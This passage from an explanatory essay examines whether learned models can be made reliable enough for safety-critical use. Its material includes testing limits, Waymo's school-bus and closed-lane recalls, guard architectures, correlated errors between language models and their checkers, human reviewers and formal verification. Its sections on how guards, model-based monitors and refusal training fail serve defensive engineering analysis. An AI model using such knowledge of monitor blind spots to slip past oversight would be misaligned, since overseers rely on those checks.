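Butler and Finelli tried such a model on six programs from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. In program A1, the chance that a single input caused a failure fell from 98% to 11% and then to 0.3% as programmers removed the first bugs. By the sixth stage it was 0.08%. At that rate, a flight computer that reads ten inputs a second would still fail about every two minutes, but the trend looks excellent because each repair cut the failure probability to about a quarter of its previous value, on average.

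If that trend continued, A1 would reach the aircraft target of about 3 failures in 10^15 inputs after 23 repairs. Unfortunately, a bug that causes failures a quarter as often takes four times as long to find. At ten inputs a second, the model gives these waiting times:

| Bug | Average time to find it |
|---|---|
| 7th | 26 minutes |
| 10th | 31 hours |
| 14th | 1 year |
| 18th | 290 years |
| 23rd | 340,000 years |

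The last figure is rough because it extends a line through six points to 23. But the conclusion hardly depends on the line's slope. Another of the six programs improved about 37-fold with each repair and needed only nine repairs, yet the ninth bug would still have taken 45,000 years to find. To reach a target by testing and repairing, programmers have to find a bug that causes failures only slightly more often than the target allows. That takes almost as long as proving directly, by testing, that the program meets the target, which is impossibly long.

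Real programs do contain such rare bugs. *Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin, 2005) cites Edward Adams's 1984 analysis of design errors reported by IBM's customers between 1975 and 1980. A third of the reports concerned faults that would each cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years of operation. IBM learned of them because it had so many customers. If 10,000 machines run the same program, a fault that causes one failure per 5,000 years of operation will cause about two failures a year across them.

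Fixing such a fault has about a 1 in 500 chance of preventing a failure for any one customer over ten years. If the fix is more likely than that to cause a failure, the customer is better off without it.

### What a repair is for a learned model

Developers whose pedestrian detector misses people at night can collect more night-time photographs and train a new model from scratch. They can also *fine-tune* the existing model, which means training it a little further on the new examples. Or they can leave the model alone and either add a rule to the code around it, such as a lower speed limit after dark, or keep the car off unlit roads.

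Reliability growth models assume that the latest repair worked, but developers who have retrained a detector can check this only by testing the detector again. It may still miss a person under an umbrella at night if none of the added photographs showed such a person.

Fine-tuning a model to fix one failure may also make it worse at things it could already do, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. For example, fine-tuning on night scenes changes the same parameters that the model uses by day. The usual remedy is to mix old examples in with the new ones, but this protects only the abilities that those examples exercise.

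*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) uses the term *negative flip* for a case that an old model got right and its replacement gets wrong. Average accuracy doesn't show how many of these there are. If a detector improves from 95% to 96% on 10,000 photographs, it may have corrected 100 mistakes and made no new ones, or corrected 300 and made 200 new ones. A developer has to compare the two versions photograph by photograph to find out.

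In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the newer version was less likely to follow a request to reason step by step. GPT-3.5 improved on the same task. Those models are long out of date, but GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved, also did worse than its predecessor on some evaluations.

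A rule in ordinary code is easier to check and applies whenever its condition holds, but the code often relies on a learned model to detect whether it holds. "Stay stopped while the school bus's lights are flashing" is a clear rule, but a car can follow it only if it recognises the bus and the lights.

### Waymo and the school buses

In much of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025 Waymo's robotaxis began driving on too early after stopping for such buses.

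Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the road-safety regulator NHTSA, shows how an update to one part of a system can make a reasonable feature in another part dangerous. Waymo had designed its cars not to get in the way of certain vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This had caused no known trouble around stopped school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After the release, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and therefore as needing to move.

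NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, prompted by media reports. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month, and between 5 and 17 November the company updated every affected car with software that no longer prioritized getting out of the way over staying stopped for the bus. On 24 November Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked Waymo whether it had made an appropriate fix and whether it planned a recall. She cited 19 incidents that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault and no collisions.

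The violations continued. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one from 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past with the bus's stop arms still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

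This failure looks the same to a bystander as the earlier ones, but the cause seems to be different. In autumn the cars' software wrongly determined that the cars were in the way. In January the software could not identify with confidence what was in front of the car, and a person gave it the wrong answer. The November correction could have worked as intended and still not have prevented this. Passing a stopped school bus, which a parent or regulator sees as one failure, may be several faults that engineers need to repair separately.

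On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier recall solved the problem. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the correction.

Most of the violations NHTSA counted came after the repair, but that period was also much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo had corrected every car, and the query came almost a year later. Even if the repair cut the monthly number of violations by three-quarters, most of the total could have come afterwards. But Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). If the violations also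 stopped then, the later ones happened within about four months, and the monthly number fell by at most about half. Outsiders can't calculate the rate because NHTSA treats the total as confidential, and a query is not a finding that the repair failed.

### Closed lanes and police signals

Waymo's handling of freeway construction needed more rounds of repair. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed how it handled planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where work was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and updated the software. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed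 the car when it might be in one. Every driverless car had the update by 29 June.

Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes. On 6 November, the company released an update meant to keep cars away from such lanes. Three days later, three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, citing the recall filing). California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall but did not yet have a permanent remedy. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

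Keeping the cars off freeways is the only repair here that is sure to prevent the failure, and an engineer can verify it without understanding the model. It also removes a useful part of the service. The software updates did not eliminate the failure. They may have made it rarer, but outsiders can't tell because nobody outside Waymo knows how many closures its cars handled correctly.

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, about how its cars respond to officers directing traffic by hand. One car had followed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked the officer from view, and a collision followed, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished updating the cars on 6 November, so it is too early to know how well this repair works.

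Reports of these recalls give several different vehicle counts, because the fleet grew and the documents cover different parts of it:

| Document | Vehicles | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| First school-bus investigation, October 2025 | 2,000 | NHTSA's estimate for cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system |
| School-bus recall, December 2025 | 3,067 | Waymo's count of driverless cars that had the faulty software |
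| Construction-zone recall, mid-2026 | 3,871 | Fifth-generation cars able to drive on freeways without a driver |
| School-bus query, November 2026 | 2,895 | Cars in NHTSA's review of the December recall |
| Closed-lane and police-signal recalls, November 2026 | 4,488 | Fifth- and sixth-generation cars, apparently the whole driverless fleet |

The total of 4,488 comes from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The query probably covers fewer cars than the December recall because Waymo has since retired some of them. None of these numbers is a count of failures. Waymo put the share of cars with the defect at 100% in both the school-bus and construction-zone recalls because all the recalled cars ran the same software.

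### A better average with the same failure in it

All this happened while Waymo's cars had about 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. A fleet can become safer overall while becoming more dangerous in some situations. Suppose a fleet has 100 injury crashes a year, one of them in a construction zone. If an update prevents 20 of the others but doubles the crashes in construction zones, the total falls to 81 even though the people who work in those zones are in more danger.

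Some failures don't appear in the crash total. The school districts in Austin and Atlanta recorded 25 school-bus violations, including one in which a car stopped and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. None led to a reported collision, so a regulator who looked only at injuries would have had no reason to act until a car hit a child. Statistically, 25 violations without a reported collision rule out only a collision risk above about 11% per violation, so they are poor evidence that passing a school bus is safe.

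People pass school buses too, as five other vehicles did in Austin that January morning, and Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers do this before it decided on the recall. If the cars do it less often than people, replacing human drivers with them protects children even before any repair. That is a good argument against taking the cars off the road, but it doesn't weaken the case for repairing them, because one good update would correct the whole fleet, while a regulator can't retrain every driver in Texas.

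### Do imperfect repairs still help?

In *Does Software Have to Be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* (2013), the software safety specialist Peter Bishop argues that engineers can limit the number of failures over a system's whole life if they keep repairing it in use, even when many repairs don't work. Growth models are still a poor way to prove before release that a program meets an extreme reliability target.

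Suppose a system has *N* dangerous faults, and after each failure the engineers have a probability *q* of removing the fault that caused it. Each fault then causes at most 1/*q* failures on average, so the expected total for the system is at most *N*/*q*. With 20 faults and repairs that work half the time, that is at most 40 failures, however long people use the system. If one failure in ten leads to an accident, the expected number of accidents is at most four.

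This formula does not include the size of the fleet. A larger fleet runs into the faults sooner but doesn't run into more of them, so the same 40 failures are spread over more miles. The rate would be 4 failures per 100 million miles over a billion miles, and 0.04 per 100 million over 100 billion miles.

Repairs can also add faults, and the JetBlue incident suggests that this happens even in certified software. If each repair adds *r* new faults on average, the expected total number of failures becomes *N*/(*q* − *r*). If *r* is 1/4, the limit in the example rises from 40 failures to 80. If *r* is as large as *q*, there is no limit, because the engineers add faults as fast as they remove them.

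Every number in this formula is harder to estimate for a learned model. Retraining may add faults that nobody notices for months, so *r* could be large. *N* is also uncertain, because it isn't clear whether missing a person under an umbrella and missing one in a wheelchair count as one fault or two. If a detector has thousands of rare weaknesses, the limit may be too high to be reassuring. New features also add faults. Waymo's school-bus problem, for example, came from an update to its predictions rather than a faulty repair.

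Waymo's injury rate has stayed low through many releases, which is some evidence that its updates do more good than harm, or at least no great harm. Monitoring also helped the company trace the school-bus fault to an event on 22 September 2025 that had led to no citation, and it could repair the fault only because it had noticed the failures. A hospital that never learns which tumours its software missed cannot use those misses to correct the software.

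Bishop's argument also requires the failures that reveal the faults to be tolerable. People could tolerate 40 robotaxis stopping in the wrong lane to find 20 faults, but not 40 regional blackouts.

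## Whether a reliable system can be built around an unreliable model

When a failure would be too harmful to learn from, engineers have to stop it before it takes effect. They can do this with a *guard*, a separate and usually simpler component that checks the model's output while the system runs and blocks or replaces anything unsafe. This can prevent a model failure from becoming a system failure.

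Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this approach. They doubt that careful training and testing can make the model itself trustworthy enough to justify strong safety claims, so they prefer to assume that it will sometimes fail and to trust it as little as possible. Most of the argument for safety then depends on the guard, which programmers can write and check like any other safety-critical program.

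### Software of uncertain pedigree

Engineers had a similar problem long before learned models. They wanted to use bought-in software, such as operating systems and compilers, in safety-related equipment, but they usually couldn't see how its makers had built it. The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, commissioned two reports on the subject from the consultancy Adelard, published in 2001. In *Justifying the use of software of uncertain pedigree (SOUP)*, Bishop, Bloomfield and Froome summarise one of these reports and suggest isolating such software from the rest of the system, restricting which of its features other programs can use, checking its results, and adding external interlocks that limit the harm if it fails.

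Their example is DUST-EXPERT, a program that advised factories on preventing dust explosions. It ran on Microsoft Windows, and nobody on the project could vouch for its reliability. They didn't need to, because a user would notice if the screen froze. The program also redisplayed the user's entries so the user could spot corrupted values, and it calculated with ranges instead of single numbers, which exposed unstable calculations. The developers ran statistical tests to show that it would give a dangerous answer no more than once in 1,000 consultations.

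Bought-in software is therefore another possible reference class for learned models. In some ways it is a better fit than printers or airliners, since its buyers also have to treat it as a sealed box. Its record is fairly encouraging, because widely used products tend to improve as users report faults. Bishop and Bloomfield's theory puts a lower limit on the average time to failure after a total usage time *t*:

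*e* × *t* / (*N* × *d*)

Here *e* is about 2.718, *N* is the number of faults at release, and *d* is how many times a fault causes a failure before someone fixes it. A product with 100 faults, each fixed after its first failure, would average at least 27 years between failures once its users had accumulated 1,000 years of use. But new features bring new faults with no history of use, so a product that keeps changing may never get more reliable. Developers of learned models release new versions often, and retraining is less certain to fix a fault than correcting a line of code.

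The bigger difference is that a Windows crash is obvious, while a learned model's wrong answer usually looks just like a right one. The guard has to be able to distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

### A guarded drone, step by step

Suppose a learned model flies a drone that inspects a fenced-off quarry. The drone must never leave the quarry, because there are houses nearby.

1. The model proposes a movement. It looks at the camera images and requests a direction and speed.
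2. A monitor checks the request. This conventional program reads the drone's position and velocity from the navigation system and calculates where the drone could still stop. At 20 metres per second, a drone that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 50 metres to stop. It travels another 10 metres if the monitor takes half a second to react.
3. A backup takes over if necessary. If the drone comes within 60 metres of the boundary while heading towards it at that speed, a conventional guidance program overrides the model, stops the drone and lands it.

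The *safe envelope* is the area in which the monitor lets the model fly the drone. The monitor needs no information about what the model detected or why it chose a direction. If the monitor, the backup and the hardware work, even a model that gives random commands can't take the drone over the houses. Bloomfield and Rushby give a virtual fence like this as an example of a guard that engineers can fully assure, and an industry guideline for unmanned aircraft endorses the general approach.

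This guard protects only the people outside the fence. The drone could still fly into a crane inside the fence. The guard also fails if someone jams the satellite signals it uses to locate the drone. If the model relies on the same signals, both will fail at once.

Designers can sometimes change the system's task to make a simple guard possible. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own track, so that it doesn't have to recognise pedestrians and other traffic. This makes the bus less useful but much easier to make safe.

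### A list of every known mistake

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center studied a different kind of guard for aircraft, the *safety net*, in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. They looked at collision avoidance, where a table gives the pilot the right advice for each combination of positions and movements. The full table needs hundreds of gigabytes, while a current flight management computer may have half a gigabyte of memory. A learned model can compress the table, but it gets some entries wrong.

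The researchers therefore ran their trained models on every entry and stored each one the models got wrong, with the right answer, in a second, much smaller table. In flight, a checking program searches this smaller table first. If the current situation is there, the program gives the stored answer. Otherwise, it runs the model.

| | Turn left or right | Climb or descend |
|---|---|---|
| **Entries in the original table** | 2.2 million | 36 million |
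| **Entries the models got right** | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| **Mistakes to store** | About 7,500 | About 800,000 |
| **Size of models and stored mistakes** | 5 megabytes | 223 megabytes |

A worse model would be just as safe with a longer list of its mistakes. A 2% error rate would normally rule a component out of any aircraft, but here the system only has to use some memory to store the list.

The guarantee covers only the situations in the table, and the system rounds each real situation to the nearest one. The table for turns has 41 bearings for the full circle. If they are evenly spaced, an approaching aircraft at the edge of the table's range could be more than 4,000 feet to one side of the position the system uses for it. The researchers also used simplified versions of the real collision-avoidance systems, and the tables for the real systems would be up to 10,000 times larger.

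Safety checks work because someone has already written down the right answer for every situation. No one has done this for a pedestrian detector, so its developers cannot list all its mistakes in advance. They need a check that can catch mistakes nobody has seen before, and it will miss some.

### When the guard has the same blind spot

Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 demands and its guard misses one failure in 1,000. If the guard's misses have nothing to do with what made the model fail, the whole system fails once in a million demands:

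0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

Two mediocre components would then make a very good system. But sometimes one cause defeats both. Low sun might dazzle the model's camera and the guard's camera at the same moment. Engineers call this a *common cause*. If the guard is blind in 10% of the cases where the model fails, and still misses one in 1,000 of the others, the calculation becomes:

0.001 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0001

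The system now fails about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often as before.

| Share of the model's failures that also blind the guard | The system fails about once in |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 demands |
| 0.1% | 500,000 |
| 1% | 91,000 |
| 10% | 9,900 |
| All | 1,000 |

Making the guard better at catching failures outside the shared blind spot barely helps. Even if it missed only one in a million of those, the system in which the blind spot covers 10% of the model's failures would still fail once in 10,000 demands. The developers have to make the model fail less often or remove the shared cause, for example by giving the guard a radar instead of a second camera.

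Testing also can't confirm that two very reliable components fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine program versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. Even if they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often, a hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure.

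### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Engineers once hoped that if several teams wrote the same program without talking to each other, the versions would fail independently. The system would run all the versions and take a majority vote. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

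Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They accepted each version only after it passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program. Twenty-three versions were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed.

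But the 27 programs failed together about ten times as often as they would have if their failures had been independent. At the failure rates Knight and Leveson measured, two or more independent programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs. The actual number was 1,255. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the programmers had made the same mistake. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot about 180 degrees. The specification did not cause the shared mistakes, and neither did a shared teacher, since the joint failures involved programs from both universities. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

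Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misrepresenting it. The experiment covered one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience. The original paper concluded only that engineers can't calculate the benefit of voting by assuming that the versions fail independently, not that voting is useless. Butler and Finelli report that later experiments reached the same conclusion.

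In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on a much larger scale, using twelve language models to write programs for 224 problems. A single program passed every test for its problem 88% of the time on average, and a majority vote of five raised this to 91%. This gain was less than half of what independent failures would have allowed, and less than a third when all five programs came from the same model. Requesting a different programming language or rewording the request helped much less than using different models.

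Voting can still be useful. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) mentions another experiment in which a vote among three AI-written versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. That reduction of about two-thirds is far smaller than the thousandfold improvement in the first calculation above.

### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Many developers use one language model to check another. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions to see how often this might fail. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar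 errors, as did more accurate models, even from different companies. When one model graded another, it tended to accept wrong answers that it would also have given.

A more recent paper, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), found even closer agreement. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Shared errors only partly explain this gap, since a vote can also let many weak models overrule a strong one. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the vote often failed to select it.

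These figures show how often two models agree *when both are wrong*. For a guard, what matters is how often both are wrong in the first place. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two models with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂:

joint error = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the product for independent errors. The second depends on ρ, the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are independent. In the example of the guard with a 10% blind spot, ρ is only 0.1.

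Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 openly available models whether various statements were true. The average correlation between two models' errors was about 0.25. If that held for a model and a guard that each fail once in 1,000 demands, they would fail together about once in 4,000 demands. But the tested models made mistakes far more often than that, and rare errors could be more or less correlated than common ones.

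Pairing models from different families made little difference. Gorbett and colleagues measured this with simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, the correlation between failures fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. The models were wrong so often that much of the overlap would have occurred by chance. In a more reliable pair, almost all the overlap would come from the correlation, so the same reduction in correlation would prevent over a quarter of the joint failures. Even then, buying the model and its guard from different companies would leave them far from independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that models from different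 companies are not necessarily independent. One reason is that companies train their models on much of the same public text.

### Guards that have to see

The quarry drone's guard needs only the drone's position, but a self-driving car's guard needs the positions of other people, and the best known way to recognise people in camera images is with a learned model.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car in Arizona hit and killed a woman who was walking with a bicycle. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that the software kept reclassifying her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle and back to an unknown object, so it never correctly predicted her path. A guard that used the same software's perception data to check the car's plans would have had the same problem.

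A guard can instead use a simple radar that brakes for anything ahead without identifying it. Engineers can assure such a system more easily, but it brakes hard for harmless objects and deals with only some kinds of crash. The American Automobile Association tested the automatic brakes in existing cars and found that they helped somewhat against rear-end collisions, but not at all against collisions with cars crossing from the side at a junction.

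Bloomfield and Rushby propose using several layers, as nuclear power stations do. A reactor has a control system for normal running, a second system that steps in to keep it within safe limits, and a shutdown system as a last resort. In a car, the middle layer could be a second learned model that detects only obstacles. If the main model classifies the object ahead as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it, the second model can move the car into another lane before the emergency brake, the last layer, has to act. The middle layer doesn't have to be very reliable, because the emergency brake is still there. Its main purpose is to make hard braking rare enough for passengers to tolerate. The emergency brake is still the weak point, because it can't protect against crashes it wasn't built to detect.

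### When stopping isn't safe

A guard also needs a safe fallback after it rejects the model's output. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if the programs disagreed. The Airbus A310 also ran two programs for its flaps and slats, which are movable surfaces on the wings. If they disagreed for long enough, the system disconnected, and the crew could still land.

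Stopping the trains is inconvenient but usually safe. An airliner can't stop in mid-air, and its crew can't fly for long with every flight-control computer switched off. A car can stop, but not always safely; Waymo's cars have stopped in freeway lanes. If a system has no safe state, the backup has to do the model's job, at least for a while. The backup then can't be much simpler than the model, and engineers lose much of the advantage of having a guard.

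Software agents have a related problem, because some of their actions, such as sending an email or deleting a database that has no backup, can't be undone. The guard therefore has to check each such action before allowing it, which slows the agent down. Keeping backups would make it possible to restore data after a deletion that the guard wrongly allowed.

### Output that no program can check

Some output, like the computer-checked proofs described earlier, is easy to check even if it was hard to produce. A program can confirm that a timetable never puts two trains on the same stretch of track at once, whether or not the model that produced it is reliable.

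A summary of a patient's record is much harder to check. A program can check that every drug in the summary also appears in the record, and that no dose exceeds a fixed limit. These checks would catch many invented facts. But no simple program can detect whether the summary has left out a remark that should have worried the doctor. The right output can also depend on information the guard doesn't have. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that when someone asks a chatbot to rewrite an essay, a guard may be unable to distinguish helping a foreign student with English from helping someone plagiarise.

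Developers often add a rule each time they discover a new kind of bad output. This works if there are only a few kinds. In an example Bloomfield and Rushby take from the safety researcher Philip Koopman, one system has 100 serious faults, each of which causes a failure once in 100 million demands, and another has 100,000 faults, each of which does so once in 100 billion. Both systems fail once in a million demands. After a billion demands, developers will have seen practically all the faults in the first system, but only about 1% of those in the second. Rules based on that experience would protect the first system very well but be nearly useless for the second. Open-ended systems such as chatbots are probably more like the second.

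Many developers put the guard inside the model by training it to refuse harmful requests, which prevents a lot of harm in practice. But the refusals depend on the same interpretation of the request as the answers do, so a single misinterpretation can cause the model both to fail to refuse and to give a harmful answer. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want checks outside the model as well.

### People as guards

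When no program can check the output, companies often ask a person to do it. If a model fails once in 1,000 demands, a reviewer who catches 90% of its failures reduces the system's failure rate to one in 10,000, as did the guard that missed 10%. Whether people catch that many depends a lot on how they work with the model.

Reviewing a model that is nearly always right is dull, and people get used to approving its answers. Bloomfield and Rushby describe this as the well-known problem of *automation bias*, in which people either ignore an automated system or trust it completely. The Uber car had a safety driver to take over if it went wrong, but crash investigators found that a phone had distracted the driver. Waymo's remote assistant was paying attention when a car in Austin sent a question about a school bus, but still gave the wrong answer.

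The experiments on trust described earlier also suggest that people are not very good at judging when to overrule a machine. Some overruled an automated aid too often after seeing it make easy mistakes, while others probably trusted a strong language model too much. People reviewing a strong model's answers may therefore approve the ones that most need checking.

The best evidence for human review is the Swedish mammography trial, which suggests that people and a learned model can do better together than people alone, at least in this task. But the trial didn't measure how many of the model's mistakes the radiologists corrected, so it doesn't show how effective they were as a safeguard.

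Radiologists also have an advantage over most reviewers because they are experts and can look at the X-ray itself, not only the model's conclusion. A patient who asks a chatbot for medical advice has neither the training nor the evidence to check the answer. A doctor who approves a summary without opening the record isn't much better placed, because nothing in the summary shows that a fact is missing. Reading the whole record first would take up most of the time the model was supposed to save.

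## Whether a learned model can itself be certified

When neither a program nor a person can reliably catch a model's mistakes, its developers have to show that the model itself rarely makes dangerous ones. They can try to prove that it never breaks a particular rule, or use statistics to estimate an upper limit on how often it fails. Either approach can work for a small model with a narrow task, but both get much harder when nobody can say exactly what the model should do.

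### Proving one property of a network

*Formal verification* of a neural network means proving mathematically that its output meets a condition for every input in some region. If a verification program finishes, it returns either a proof or a counterexample, which is an input in the region whose output doesn't meet the condition.

Many networks consist mostly of simple units that add up their inputs and pass on the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. A toy network might have two such units and two inputs, *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 1. One unit calculates *a* − *b*, the other calculates *b* − *a*, and the output is the sum of what they pass on. A developer might want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.

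The quick way is to bound each unit separately. Each passes on at most 1, so the output is at most 2. That bound is true but too loose, because it ignores that the two units can't both be positive. A more careful program considers two cases. If *a* is at least as large as *b*, the second unit passes on zero and the output is *a* − *b*. Otherwise the first unit passes on zero and the output is *b* − *a*. The output is at most 1 in both cases, and they cover every input, so the property holds. If the developer had asked for an output of at most 0.9, the program would have returned a counterexample, such as *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.

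Each unit whose output could be either positive or zero can double the number of cases a verifier must check. In 2017 Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a verification program that avoids splitting most units into separate cases, and tested it on early networks for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network had 300 units, which allows up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90.

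Reluplex checked ten properties of neural networks that advise a drone on avoiding other aircraft. One property requires that a network not prefer the advice "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.5 degrees of dead ahead, and flying fast and almost straight at the drone. Reluplex proved this for the networks tested, and found a counterexample to another property. The proof covers every such encounter, whereas a million simulated encounters could have missed a bad one between the tested positions.

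Levy and Perl write that exact proofs become impractical for networks with more than a few thousand units, but their evidence comes from older tools. By 2025 the annual competition for verification programs had included problems ranging from the ACAS Xu networks to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. For the largest networks, the proof usually covers only very small changes to one picture. Within that range, most units either stay positive or stay zero, so the program has few separate cases to check. Larger ranges are still difficult. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reported in 2026 that no tool for checking collision-avoidance networks was both scalable and complete (guaranteed to reach an answer eventually). Developers can therefore prove substantial properties only for small networks.

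An earlier study divided a simplified version of the ACAS Xu input space into 304,000 boxes and checked whether the network agreed with the official table throughout each box. A quick bounding program settled many of the boxes, and slower exact programs worked on the rest. The best networks agreed with the table about 95% of the time. A proof for a box covers every position inside it, not only those listed in the table, but the researchers had to fix both aircraft's speeds to make the problem manageable.

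### When nobody can write the property down

ACAS Xu is unusual because its table defines the correct advice. Nobody can describe "all photographs containing a pedestrian" as a region of pixel values, so people who verify vision models usually prove that small changes to a particular photograph don't alter the model's output.

A single proof can cover about 10^6990 images that all look the same to a person. A 100-by-100-pixel black-and-white photograph of a pedestrian has that many versions (5^10,000) if each pixel can be up to two shades lighter or darker. The proof gives no assurance about a different pedestrian, or about the same one after she takes a step. It may also establish only that the model gives the same answer for every version, so if the model missed her in the original, it would miss her in all of them.

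Proofs also usually concern a mathematical description of the network, while the computer in an aircraft rounds its numbers. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) treats this difference as a separate problem. Developers train a model on one computer, then rebuild it for the aircraft's hardware, which may store numbers less precisely or add them in a different order. Valot and colleagues suggest giving the rebuilt version an error budget. If a weight estimate may be wrong by at most 50 kilograms, and the trained model was never wrong by more than 40 kilograms in its tests, the rebuilt version's answers to those tests may differ from the trained model's by up to 10 kilograms.

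Traditional certification methods are well suited to checking that a copy matches the trained model, because the trained model completely specifies the copy. The developers still have to show that the trained model itself is good enough.

### Certifying a failure rate

If developers can't state a rule that the model always obeys, they can estimate how often it fails. Levy and Perl propose a two-stage procedure for regulators. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the conditions in which it applies. Levy and Perl argue that engineers can't derive this number, because deciding how much risk to accept is a social choice, like setting a speed limit. The developer then tests whether the model stays below the limit. The test doesn't require access to the weights, so an outsider can repeat it. The model must pass it again after each important update.

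For a pedestrian detector, the test would go roughly like this:

1. Sample photographs that the detector classifies correctly.
2. Alter each one many times at random, for example by adding glare or noise.
3. For each altered photograph, record the detector's confidence in the highest-scoring wrong answer.
4. Check that these confidences follow a bell curve, rescaling them if necessary, and use the curve to estimate how often a wrong answer would win.
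5. Average the results over all the photographs and add a margin for sampling error.

Researchers can use the bell curve to estimate failures too rare to appear in the sample, but only if the real confidences follow the curve far out in its tail. Levy and Perl report that the method came within 1% of the exact probabilities on the small ACAS Xu networks, and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. That is close enough for a failure that happens one time in ten, but it is little evidence that the method can estimate a one-in-a-billion failure, for which an error of even a thousandth of a percentage point would be far too large. When researchers put random typing errors into text for language models, the confidences often didn't fit a bell curve. The estimates were still close in one comparison, but the formal guarantee no longer applied.

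The margin in the last step is an even bigger obstacle. Levy and Perl calculate it with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires about ln(1/*α*) / (2*m*²) samples for a margin *m*, where *α* is the accepted chance of being wrong. For a limit of one failure in 100 and 99% confidence, that is at least 23,000 photographs. But their example is an automatic braking system, for which they borrow aviation's limit of one in a billion, and that would require more than two billion billion photographs. Counting failures directly would require about 4.6 billion tests with no failures. Hoeffding's inequality requires far more because its bound does not depend on how rare the failures are. Levy and Perl acknowledge that it is conservative, and they describe the procedure for the braking system without giving a measured failure rate.

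The aviation limit is per hour, while the method estimates a probability per altered photograph. To compare the two, a developer would have to estimate how often a car encounters each kind of glare or noise.

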